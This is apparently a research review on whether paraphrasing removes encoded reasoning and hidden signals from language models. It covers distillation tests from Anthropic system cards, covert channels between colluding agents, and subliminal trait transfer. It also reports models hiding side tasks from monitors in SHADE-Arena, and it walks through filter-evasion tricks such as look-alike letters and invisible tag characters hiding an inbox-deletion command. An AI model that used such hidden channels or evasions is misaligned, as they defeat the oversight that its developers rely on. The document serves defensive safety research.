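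The figure of 7 points is uncertain. Each copy answered 1,500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1 point per copy and 1.4 points for the difference, if the errors are independent. The comparison should be somewhat more precise than this because both copies answered the same questions. If the true gap were two standard errors above the measured one, it would be about 4.2 points. Five times that is 21 points, which is still less than half of what reasoning contributes.

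The assumption of proportional loss is harder to defend. A code with enough repetition could lose a fifth of its signals and still work perfectly, and the gap would then be zero however much the model relied on the code. Roger also pointed out that reasoning may have diminishing returns. If a little visible reasoning supplies most of the 50 points, a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning that adds only a few points.

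### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has repeated Roger's procedure in at least three system cards, under the heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and risks.

| Model | Scratchpads | Paraphraser | Accuracy measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Roger's test) | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
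| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | an internal maths benchmark |

In all three cards, Anthropic describes the accuracy of the two copies as "very similar". The Opus 4.5 test used AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students, which has only 30 questions. Each copy answered every question 16 times, giving 480 answers per copy. If both copies were right 90% of the time, for example, the standard error of the difference could be almost 2 points. If that error is multiplied by five, as in Roger's calculation, the test might miss nearly 10 points of hidden reasoning.

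Anthropic switched paraphrasers for Opus 4.6 because the old one, which Roger had used, more often repeated large chunks of the original text. Any hidden code in a repeated chunk would have survived intact. The result did not change with the new paraphraser, so copying is less likely to explain the earlier results.

All three tests used a version of the model from before the end of training, because the procedure is expensive. Anthropic argues that encoded reasoning would develop gradually, and that most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by then. This is reasonable if encoded reasoning does develop gradually, but nobody has checked by running the test at several points in training.

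### When equal scores prove little

Equal scores could mean there was no code, or that the paraphraser preserved it, as the mild one did with five of the six codes in the loan experiment. The paraphraser could also have replaced one signal with another, as partly happened with "employment" and "job", and the copy could then learn the new one. Roger relied on random word choice to prevent this, and thought the chunked version, with its less regular style, was a useful comparison. A signal in the order of the steps or the choice of method would survive both versions.

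The paraphraser was also an older model from the same family as the model under test. If it had learned the same code, it might have kept that code in its paraphrases. Roger thought this very unlikely, but agreed that a paraphraser from another family would be better. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but getting it to paraphrase long texts was very hard.

The base model might also fail to learn the code from either set of scratchpads. Both copies would then do equally badly, and comparing them would be uninformative. A third measurement checks for this by comparing the copy trained on the originals with the reasoning model it imitates. If the copy does nearly as well, it cannot be missing anything important. Roger found only a small difference. Anthropic found a small drop for Opus 4.5, but this may have a simpler cause, because the training examples kept only the final boxed answer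 from the part of the response that users see.

*StegoBench* tests whether training on examples can teach models 18 known methods of hiding messages in text. Training worked when the code depended on local choices between tokens. For one method based on word choice, the trained models got 0.2% to 1.7% of the hidden bits wrong, and for another, 0.7% to 3.2%. A base model trained on thousands of scratchpads could therefore probably learn a simple synonym code. A code that depends on the structure of a whole text may be harder to learn, so the paraphrase-and-distil test would be less likely to reveal it.

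The original model may have used a code even if the copy does well without one. Roger suggests that a code might help a model learn to reason during reinforcement learning and then no longer be needed. The copy would learn the good habits that the code had made possible from the paraphrased scratchpads, and it would score well even though the original model still used the code.

Running the same test on a model whose reasoning contains a known code, to see whether the gap appears, would settle some of these doubts. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* reports such a positive control for a related measure, which paraphrases the chain instead of training a copy. For a model deliberately trained to encode its reasoning, the measure was negative with every paraphrasing method tested, as expected if the model depends on exact wording. Anthropic's cards do not describe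 a control for the distillation test.

### When a difference proves little

If the copy trained on paraphrases had done clearly worse, a code would have been only one possible explanation, because the paraphraser may also lose or distort steps in the argument. In one of Roger's published samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly worked out that csc 330° is −2 and then wrote that it would double-check. The paraphraser introduced the check with the words "This is wrong." The copy trained on such paraphrases learned to do the same. On the same problem, it found the correct cosine, declared it wrong, and incorrectly argued that the value should be negative. Training on many examples like this could lower accuracy even in a model that had never used a code.

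An unfamiliar style can have the same effect, because a base model more easily imitates text that resembles its training data. Roger tried to limit this by telling the paraphraser to use plain English and common mathematical notation.

Roger also deleted random words from the scratchpads before training one of the smaller base models on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Missing words would damage an ordinary argument as well as a fragile code, and Roger considered the result ambiguous. Comparing the original scratchpads with the paraphrases is more informative, because if only the originals had contained a code, deletion should have hurt them more. There was no significant difference.

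When researchers know the code, they can test more directly whether a model relies on it by changing the signal and seeing whether the answer changes. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports such a test on a model that had learned to encode the state of the coin in a puzzle about a flipped coin. The researchers started the model's reasoning with the code for one state, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, because the model carried on from the false state. Text without a code in the same position did not reduce accuracy. Researchers can't do the same test on a released model because they don't know which signal to change.

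### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

Distillation tests a copy, so a more direct test would be to interrupt the original model after each paragraph, replace the paragraph with a paraphrase, and let the model continue. Roger and Greenblatt proposed a similar defence.

Roger tried this informally on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it distracted the model. Much of the harm came from the interruptions. Accuracy on MATH dropped by 7% when he only asked the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing. That drop is as large as his estimate of the most a hidden code could contribute, so a similar loss in a live test would not be evidence of hidden reasoning.

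After reading several paraphrased paragraphs, the model will probably start to imitate the paraphraser's style, so the paraphraser will be rewriting text that already resembles its own. Small errors can also build up over a long chain. The model may also notice that its reasoning has been altered and respond to that. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) sets out to test this by having models continue from chains in which another model has paraphrased the first half.

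One remedy is to divide scratchpads into blocks, paraphrase the first few, and train a copy of the model on the result, so that it learns to continue after interruptions and from paraphrased text. Training a second copy on the same blocks without paraphrasing would show how much of the loss came from the division alone. But the first copy could learn a code that survives paraphrasing, which is also a weakness of the distillation test.

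### Reasoning that no paraphraser can reach

The tests cover hidden reasoning only in maths problems solved without outside tools, where there may be little reason to hide anything. In the experiments where models did learn codes, training had penalized something in the visible reasoning.

Such pressure can arise by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had let the programs that assign rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it was confined to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Most of the accidental pressure therefore fell on work that the paraphrase test did not cover. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how the model reasons.

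The company concludes from the test only that if the scratchpad's readable text doesn't mention a topic, the text is probably not helping the model reason about it. Any reasoning about that topic would have to fit within a single pass through the model. The company does not trust the scratchpad to mention everything that matters to the model's decision.

Filler tokens are a partial exception. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview gains a little from meaningless sequences such as "1 2 3", because each token gives the network more computation. These computations run in parallel and can't build on one another the way written steps can. Paraphrasing would not remove this benefit, since a paraphrase of similar length provides about as many tokens.

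A model can also leave a topic out of its reasoning, in which case there is no code for a paraphraser to remove. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 4% to 5% of attempts with its reasoning visible. Anthropic attributes the model's advantage over earlier models at high reasoning budgets to scratchpads that stayed on the main task and did not name the side task.

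### What replaced the test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, has no section on encoded content, but it reports other measures of how well a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. One uses maths and physics problems from a suite that OpenAI published, each with a small number of known solutions. A grader checks whether a model that answered correctly also wrote down one of those solutions. Mythos 5 did so about as often as other Claude models. This test would catch a model that skips steps, but not one that writes out a full solution and encodes a second message in its wording.

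Another measure is how well a model can control its scratchpad on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model would need some of this control to use a code deliberately, though the control is not itself encoded reasoning. Anthropic also describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before, with more jargon, and says that reward programs again received a small fraction of the model's reasoning by mistake.

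These are good reasons to run the paraphrase test again. Schulz mentions that OpenAI's o3 had already developed something like a dialect, using ordinary terms in unusual ways. The copies' scores should differ if such language is shorthand that only the model understands, but not if it is jargon that a paraphraser can translate.

### Can models encode their reasoning at all?

A different approach is to tell a model to hide its reasoning and see whether it can. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested 28 models from six families. Each had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while spelling out a sequence of numbers with the first letters of its sentences, using a code that assigned a letter to each digit. Karpov switched off the models' separate internal reasoning where possible. Claude Opus 4.5 performed best.

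| Digits to hide | Individual numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

Counting is much easier than reasoning, because the model only has to continue a regular sequence, not work anything out from the hidden digits. When Karpov asked five models to solve a hidden maths problem in the same way, none managed it in 83 attempts. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers, but its code did not work in either case, so it probably solved the problems without writing down any steps.

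Other direct tests had similar results. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models struggle to reason in ciphers, and concluded that ciphered reasoning may be an ineffective way to evade a monitor. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that models normally could not hide even short messages from a monitor, but succeeded when they had a private scratchpad and could agree on a code beforehand.

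These results make it less likely that the distillation tests missed an elaborate code. However, the researchers chose the codes, and an acrostic is awkward for a model that writes from left to right. A code that emerged during training would be easy for the model to use. In *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, models trained with reinforcement learning to avoid banned strings learned simple disguises, such as misspelling the invented word "tumpus" as "tumpsus". Learning to reason in a real code seemed hard for the models and training methods of the time.

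Models also appear to be getting better at hiding reasoning. In Karpov's counting task, the share of numbers that Claude Opus models hid correctly, averaged over all lengths, rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the failures on hidden maths problems come from an earlier generation of models. Karpov tested only what models can do when asked, and suggests training them on the task as the next step.

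## Can paraphrasing remove hidden signals that pass from one model to another?

Hidden signals can pass between models in messages they exchange while working together, or in text that one model writes and another learns from. Paraphrasing can weaken the signals in both cases, but it does not reliably remove them.

### Messages between cooperating models

Two agents need a shared convention to exchange hidden messages in text that an overseer can read. If a paraphraser rewrites the text, the convention has to survive the rewriting.

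According to Schulz, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) systematically tested many paraphrasers and found that two language models trained explicitly against a paraphraser could still collude, given enough optimization pressure. As in training on paraphrased reasoning, the reward favours any signal that survives paraphrasing.

Newer models may not even need the training. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that frontier agents improvise covert channels at test time.

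Agents can more easily learn to evade a paraphraser that always behaves the same way. Dimgba and Williams describe two network engineering projects that tried to avoid this problem by varying their normalization rules. One changed the rules over time to make them harder for the two ends of a covert channel to infer. The other chose rules according to the traffic it observed, which worked better than changing them periodically. A developer could similarly switch between paraphrasers from a pool. Dimgba and Williams's own system has a randomized rewriter, but it rewrites only text that a detector flags, so the randomness offers no protection against messages the detector misses.

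### When the message is a choice of action

Switching paraphrasers doesn't help if the signal is in something that all of them preserve. Krzyzanowski and colleagues built four models that hide messages in their choices. One was a synthetic model of hard competition maths problems, whose channel capacity they could measure exactly. The other three were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned to hide messages in the perspective of a summary, the algorithm in a Python program or the narrative mode of a short story. Paraphrasing did not remove the message in any case they could measure.

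Their alternative uses a strong model that the developer does not trust, called the brain, and a small trusted model that has had no access to the secret, called the hand. Whenever the brain reaches a decision point, the hand writes the first few tokens of the next passage and the brain continues from there. If the hand begins with "Try a proof by induction", for example, the brain cannot signal anything by choosing induction over another method. The hand's choice cannot depend on the secret, so it prevents the brain from signalling through its choice of strategy, just as the coin toss prevented signalling through the choice of synonyms.

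On the maths model, paraphrasing cut the capacity of the hidden channel from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision point, with a task accuracy of 0.96. At these rates, sending a 128-bit key would take about 60 decision points without paraphrasing and 1,600 with it. Four different paraphrasers gave similar results, but the codebook was known in this case.

The evidence for the three Qwen models is weaker. Krzyzanowski and colleagues report a minor loss of accuracy and a "positive bit error rate", which means only that the receiver got some bits wrong. A channel that corrupts 10% of its bits still carries about 0.53 bits of information per bit sent.

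The method also depends on keeping the secret from the hand. This is easy if the secret is a key that only the brain has, but harder if it is in a document that both models need to read, like the applicant's nationality in the loan experiment. A small model may also choose badly on tasks where the main difficulty is finding the right approach.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The second route doesn't require a message. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest.

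*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that the student model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned behaviour also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. Code and worked maths solutions could carry traits too. Filtering for content did not stop the transfer because the lists contained nothing about owls.

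Cloud and colleagues also made a theoretical argument that applies when the teacher and student start with the same parameters. According to the summary of their result in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), a training step on any teacher output either moves the student towards the teacher or is orthogonal to that direction.

The reason is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) be the matrix that shows how the outputs for input x respond to small changes in each parameter. For a small Δ, the teacher's output on x differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. One step of gradient descent moves the student in the direction

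d = average over x of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

Δ · d = average over x of ‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the trait makes no difference to the teacher's outputs on these inputs. Whether the inputs are about owls does not matter.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is 2a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training one copy, the teacher, on owls raises its b to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. A second copy, the student, learns to match this output by gradient descent. Its a changes twice as fast as its b, and it ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so it has acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls from number prompts alone. If a different model's number output were 2a − b, the same training would take b to −0.2 and reduce that model's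 preference for owls.

As Madl points out, the theorem establishes that transfer can happen, but not how much. It also covers only a single small step. A student can move towards the teacher overall without moving much in the parameters that produce the trait.

### How similar do the models have to be?

Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, which suggested that teacher and student had to share their starting parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that this is not strictly necessary. Using small Pythia and OLMo models, they trained many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical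 size of the effect when it did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Hidden signals transfer far more strongly between models that share an origin. A developer who trains a model on text from an unrelated one therefore already has some protection, at least when the data consists of numbers. The protection is less dependable for ordinary prose.

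### Rewriting the training data

A model that paraphrases training data to remove a trait can also introduce one, because it writes the new text. Gisler and colleagues demonstrated this by using the biased teacher as the paraphraser. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and then to generate paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as a software update that improved performance. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and further filters removed words associated with the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

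A student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with a favourite animal preferred that animal more often than a student of an unbiased paraphraser did, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Transfer was about as strong when the teacher paraphrased insults to its favourite animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The meaning of each sentence was fixed, so the trait probably passed through the wording, although the filters may have missed a few subtle differences in meaning.

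A clean paraphraser should be able to remove the original wording. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a harder case. The teacher model, Gemma 3 12B, was told to favour a particular person, country or religion while giving short answers to prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions. Filters removed every answer in which they detected a reference to the subject or a positive attitude to it. GPT-5.1-mini then rewrote all the remaining answers. The table shows how often the student models named the subject as their favourite. "Not paraphrased" is a control in which the researchers removed a random 10% of the data.

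| Subject | GPT-4.1, not paraphrased | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, not paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

The average fell from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, so Draganov and colleagues seem too harsh in calling the reductions marginal. But students trained on clean data almost never named these subjects, so much of the effect survived. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so a difference of less than about 20 points in a single row could be chance, including the apparent rise for the United Kingdom.

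A judge with full information about how the researchers made the data did no better. It flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the answers, depending on the subject, and removing the flagged answers usually made little difference.

Paraphrasing can also make answers worse, even ones this short. Asked who wrote *Jane Eyre*, the teacher answered "Charlotte Bronte." The paraphraser changed this to "By Charlotte Bronte," which no longer fits the question.

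Rewording the prompts is a different defence from paraphrasing the teacher's output. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the text around each maths question without changing its meaning. Student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters often acquired the teacher's trait anyway. This is a weak test of paraphrasing as a defence because the biased teacher's reasoning was left unchanged.

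### Where the signal lies

The signal in lists of numbers can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its continuation with each number. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, where the order or context of the numbers seems to matter more. Putting every list in a standard order would remove the signal carried by the order of the numbers but not the signal carried by their frequencies.

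A developer could try to ban the symbols that carry the signal, but the teacher may then express it through others. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, describe a teacher that was told to love slugs and wrote 8 slightly too often as the second digit of its numbers. When they banned 8 in that position, the teacher wrote too many 3s as the third digit, and when they banned those, it wrote too many 8s there. New excesses followed the first ban in 102 of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and never with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a teacher that loved snails began to write "snail".

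These bans applied while the teacher was generating text, so its later choices could adjust to them. The teacher can't adjust to a paraphraser that works on finished text. The signal left in the text also poorly predicts what the student learns. The widest ban that Kim and Choi tested left 81% of the difference between two teachers' character frequencies, but cut the measured transfer to a quarter of its previous level.

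In the Alpaca experiment, the signal survived both a change of wording and a change of model family, so it can't consist only of quirks that a model shares with copies of itself. One of the teacher's answers in favour of the United Kingdom listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and the paraphraser changed this to "trash bags". That removed the British wording but kept the teacher's choice of what to list. Open-ended prompts, which leave more of these choices to the teacher, produced a much stronger effect than prompts with fewer possible answers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that many models learn the same associations between a subject and certain kinds of wording and framing. If so, part of the signal is in the text's meaning, which a faithful paraphraser has to preserve.

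Even a weak signal that survives paraphrasing can matter, because a training set is large. Suppose a framing appears in 10% of a neutral teacher's answers and 11% of a biased teacher's. One answer is almost no evidence of which teacher wrote it, but 52,000 answers from the biased teacher would contain about 520 extra cases, compared with a random variation (one standard deviation) of about 68. If a paraphraser removed half of the excess, the remaining 260 would still be well above the random variation. A leak of 3 bits per kilobyte, the limit that Roger and Greenblatt found for their codes, would add up to 3,000 bits in a megabyte of training text.

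### A signal without a sender

A deliberate code works only if the receiver can decode it, so a defender can interfere, for example by changing the paraphraser without warning or never training the two models together. Subliminal learning requires neither a code nor intent on the teacher's part. It works through similar parameters or associations that most models share, so monitoring for signs of collusion would not detect it.

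Transfer through numbers is much weaker when the student model is unrelated to the teacher, but two unrelated models can still learn a deliberate code if someone trains them to use it.

The developer's filter can also add a hidden signal through its choice of which examples to remove. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teachers' outputs but almost none of the controls'. Only 22 to 52 of the 60 original prompts were left in the biased sets, so the list of surviving prompts might reveal the trait. The evidence that students learned from this list is inconclusive. If they did, paraphrasing each example would not help, because the signal would be in which examples remained. Having a trusted model answer a fixed list of prompts from scratch would remove both this signal and the teacher's wording, but it would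 also remove the skill the developer wanted to copy.

Some training methods involve no teacher-written text to paraphrase. Tang and colleagues had the student write the text while the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next token. The teacher's animal preference still passed to the student, and more consistently than through lists of numbers. Removing the names of animals from the calculation reduced the transfer sharply but did not always eliminate it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned only from its own outputs and a judge's scores, yet some of the judge's traits could still pass to some students.

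### Acting on the models instead of the text

Several groups have therefore tried to block the trait inside the models. A steering vector is a direction that pushes a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that a student mostly learns the steering vector that the teacher's instructions produced. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Kim and Choi halved the transfer by disabling the few components that encoded the trait in the teacher's numbers.

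Both methods require access to the teacher and knowledge of the trait, but Yanagisawa and colleagues' method requires neither. During the first pass through the data, it penalizes the student for moving away from its original predictions, then gradually relaxes the penalty. With maths solutions as training data, the average rise in preference for the teacher's animal fell from 3.3 to 0.9 points. The student's gain in maths fell from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although one of the five models, Llama 3 8B, lost 7.3 points of its gain. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test the defence on subliminal misalignment because they could not reliably induce it in these models.

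In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for an unknown trait in the student's parameters. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and compare the resulting parameter changes. Useful skills should vary between datasets, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally in all of them. They divide the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average change of only 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100.

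On Qwen 2.5 7B, this calculation recovered the teacher's favourite animal without any information about the trait, and removing the direction it found suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. But the calculation always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues recommend amplifying the direction first to see how the model's behaviour changes before deciding whether to remove it.

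## Where should the transformation sit, and should the original text be kept?

A filter can fail even when the cleaning works, if the program cleans the text after the filter has checked it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example with file paths. A program should return only files in the folder "/safe_dir/", so it checks that the requested path starts with those characters and then converts the path to canonical form. An attacker's request for "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the canonical form is "/", the top of the file system.

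The corrected program converts the path to its canonical form, checks that form, and returns it. A text pipeline should likewise clean the text before checking it, and then use exactly the text that passed the check.

Cleaning text after the check can create the string that the check forbids. MITRE's *CWE-179* describes a script that rejects any folder name containing "..", then deletes every tilde. The name ".~." passes, and the deletion turns it into "..". Similarly, if a program deleted invisible characters after running a text filter, a banned word with a zero-width space in the middle would pass the filter, and the deletion would restore the word.

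A pipeline that uses a paraphraser should also run it only once, store the result and send that copy to both the filter and the model. If each ran the paraphraser separately, and it chose words at random, they would get different texts, and the filter would approve a version that the model never receives. A fixed map can be applied separately because it gives both the same text.

MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. In web addresses, "%25" stands for a percent sign and "%41" for the letter A, so "%2541" becomes "%41" after one round of decoding and "A" after two. A filter between the two rounds checks only "%41". The earlier advice to decode until nothing changes is compatible with this warning if all the decoding happens before the check. Repeated decoding would still corrupt a tutorial on web addresses that is meant to show "%41".

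### When the filter and the model read different copies

Cleaning can damage formulas, code and words in some languages, so a developer may want the filter to read a cleaned copy while the model receives the original. Suppose an email assistant's filter blocks any message containing "delete the inbox". One attacker replaces some of the phrase's letters with Cyrillic look-alikes. Another adds the phrase to a friendly email in invisible tag characters. The cleaning step maps look-alikes to Latin letters and deletes tag characters.

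| Filter reads | Model reads | Phrase in look-alike letters | Phrase in tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Filter misses it, model receives it | Filter misses it, model receives it |
| Original | Cleaned copy | Filter misses it, model receives it in plain letters | Filter misses it, but cleaning removes it |
| Cleaned copy | Original | Filter blocks the email | Filter finds nothing, model receives the hidden phrase |
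| Cleaned copy | Cleaned copy | Filter blocks the email | Cleaning removes it before either reads the email |

Cleaning helps the filter when it restores a disguised word, but hides an attack from the filter when it deletes the text containing the attack. If the model has to receive the original, the filter should therefore check both the original and the cleaned copy, with a separate rule for tag characters.

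Metere's pipeline for outgoing messages follows only part of the rule. It canonicalizes characters before the detectors run, but collapses repeated punctuation and rewords the message afterwards. If the agent doubled a hyphen in a secret key, the key might pass the credential check and then be restored when the pipeline collapses the punctuation. Checking the final text again would close this gap. The pipeline also sends messages without rewording them when the paraphrasing model is unavailable, so during an outage the agent can again hide information in its choice of words.

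### What the deleted characters could have revealed

When the filter and the model both read the cleaned copy, the assistant is safe from the tag-character email, but nobody learns of the attack. The attacker can try another method, and the developer has no reason to look more closely at that sender.

Metere's design shows how this can weaken monitoring. One detector estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry, at up to 6 bits per character of Base64, and subtracts them from an allowance for the destination. The allowance refills at a fixed rate, and when it runs out, the pipeline delays or blocks further suspicious messages. But the detector runs after the canonicalizer, which has already removed any zero-width characters. A compromised agent that tries to leak a password in those characters uses up none of its allowance, although the attempt is strong evidence that something is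 wrong.

*Unvalidated Trust* proposes "dual-view checks", which inspect the raw and canonical texts side by side, and a log of every character the normalizer dropped or remapped. It recommends displaying invisible characters in code and database queries in escaped form, such as "U+200B", so that a person can see them. It also recommends recording where each piece of text came from and what each stage did to it. In one of its scenarios, a compromised phone app appends a hidden command to text it has read from a photo, and a later model treats the command as an internal instruction because it came from a trusted stage. The paper's companion design for such controls is a blueprint that has not yet been tested empirically.

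A complete log lets an investigator rebuild the original from the cleaned text, so it must contain the H(X|C(X)) bits that canonicalization removed. For the "fish taco" string, five entries would be enough. The log also contains any hidden message, so a developer who asks an AI agent to review it could expose the agent to the attack. Escaping the characters makes them visible but does not stop a model from decoding them, so the reviewing agent should have no tools that could do harm.

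An alarm for every difference between the original and transformed text would mostly catch innocent text. *Institutional Books* (2026), a paper on a pipeline for digitized books, reports that the software that reads scanned pages sometimes inserts stray zero-width spaces. A run of tag characters outside a flag emoji, however, has hardly any innocent explanation and should trigger an alarm on its own.

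The book pipeline uses two strengths of normalization. The softer one applies NFC and fixes encoding problems without changing how the text looks, and the pipeline stores this version. The harder one also applies NFKC, replaces curly quotes with straight ones and turns line breaks into spaces. The pipeline uses it only to check whether two passages contain the same text, and never stores it or shows it to users. A safety pipeline could similarly give the hard version to the filter and the soft version to the model. If it also removed tag characters from the soft version, a person could see most of the remaining differences between the two.

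Some projects keep a hash of the original file, a short code computed from its exact contents. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, replaced invalid bytes in five harmless files for text analysis but kept a hash of each original. A hash can confirm that a copy matches the original, but it can't restore a deleted character, so anyone who may need the characters as evidence has to store the file itself.

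Text may already have lost characters before it reaches a pipeline. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026), an audit of four services that supply biomedical publication records, points out that researchers normally take text as their source returns it, so they do not notice such losses. The audit compared the supplied text with a reference version of the same article, but even the reference may have been normalized. A log that starts at the developer's own cleaning step will not record anything an earlier service removed.

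### Cleaning the training data

Developers can also normalize the text used to train a filter or detector, but doing so may remove examples that it needs. *DeBERTa-ConPara* measured the effect by training a detector of AI-written text on either raw or normalized text, then testing it on either raw or normalized text. The test contained 672,000 rows, many of them altered to evade detection. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

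| Training text | Text to classify | Caught, whole test | Caught, unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% | 97.0% |

The best result came from training the detector on raw text and normalizing only the text it had to classify. RAID, one of the training collections, contains several altered versions of each article, including one with look-alike letters, one with zero-width spaces and one with changed spacing. Normalization turned these three versions back into exact copies of the original, and deduplication then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. Ordinary data lose far less. Normalization reduced the larger set of harmless files in *MaliciousSkillBench* from 44,329 distinct texts to 44,327.

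The altered examples in the training data matter most when the cleaning fails, because they provide some protection against characters that it misses, such as a look-alike missing from its table. Given raw text, the detector trained on normalized text caught 11% of the texts with look-alikes and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these rates to 86% and 74%, and cleaning the text before classification brought both to 97%.

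The evidence is stronger for one half of this advice than for the other. The last two rows of the table come from the same trained detector, so luck in training cannot explain the 2.8-point gain from cleaning before classification. The 2.1-point gap between the first and last rows could easily be chance, because three training runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by 10.7 points on this measure. The 14.3-point gap between the second and third rows is harder to dismiss as chance, and a version of the detector with extra handcrafted features showed both gaps in the same direction. All the tests used English text.

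A developer who has to normalize training text, perhaps to remove another model's hidden signals, could add altered copies afterwards. A known program would make the new alterations, so they could not carry those signals.

### Watermarks and other wanted signals

Some hidden signals are legitimate, such as watermarks, which mark text as machine-written so that a detector can recognize it later. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model slightly favours the words in one half, called the green list. Readers don't notice this, but a detector with the key can count the green words. The watermark is carried in a wording channel, so a transformation that removes everything in H(X|C(X)) removes the watermark along with any covert message.

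Suppose ordinary text is 50% green, watermarked text is 70% green, and a paraphraser leaves the pattern intact for a fifth of the words. The paraphrase will then be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% green.

| Length and version | Green words | Expected without a watermark | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
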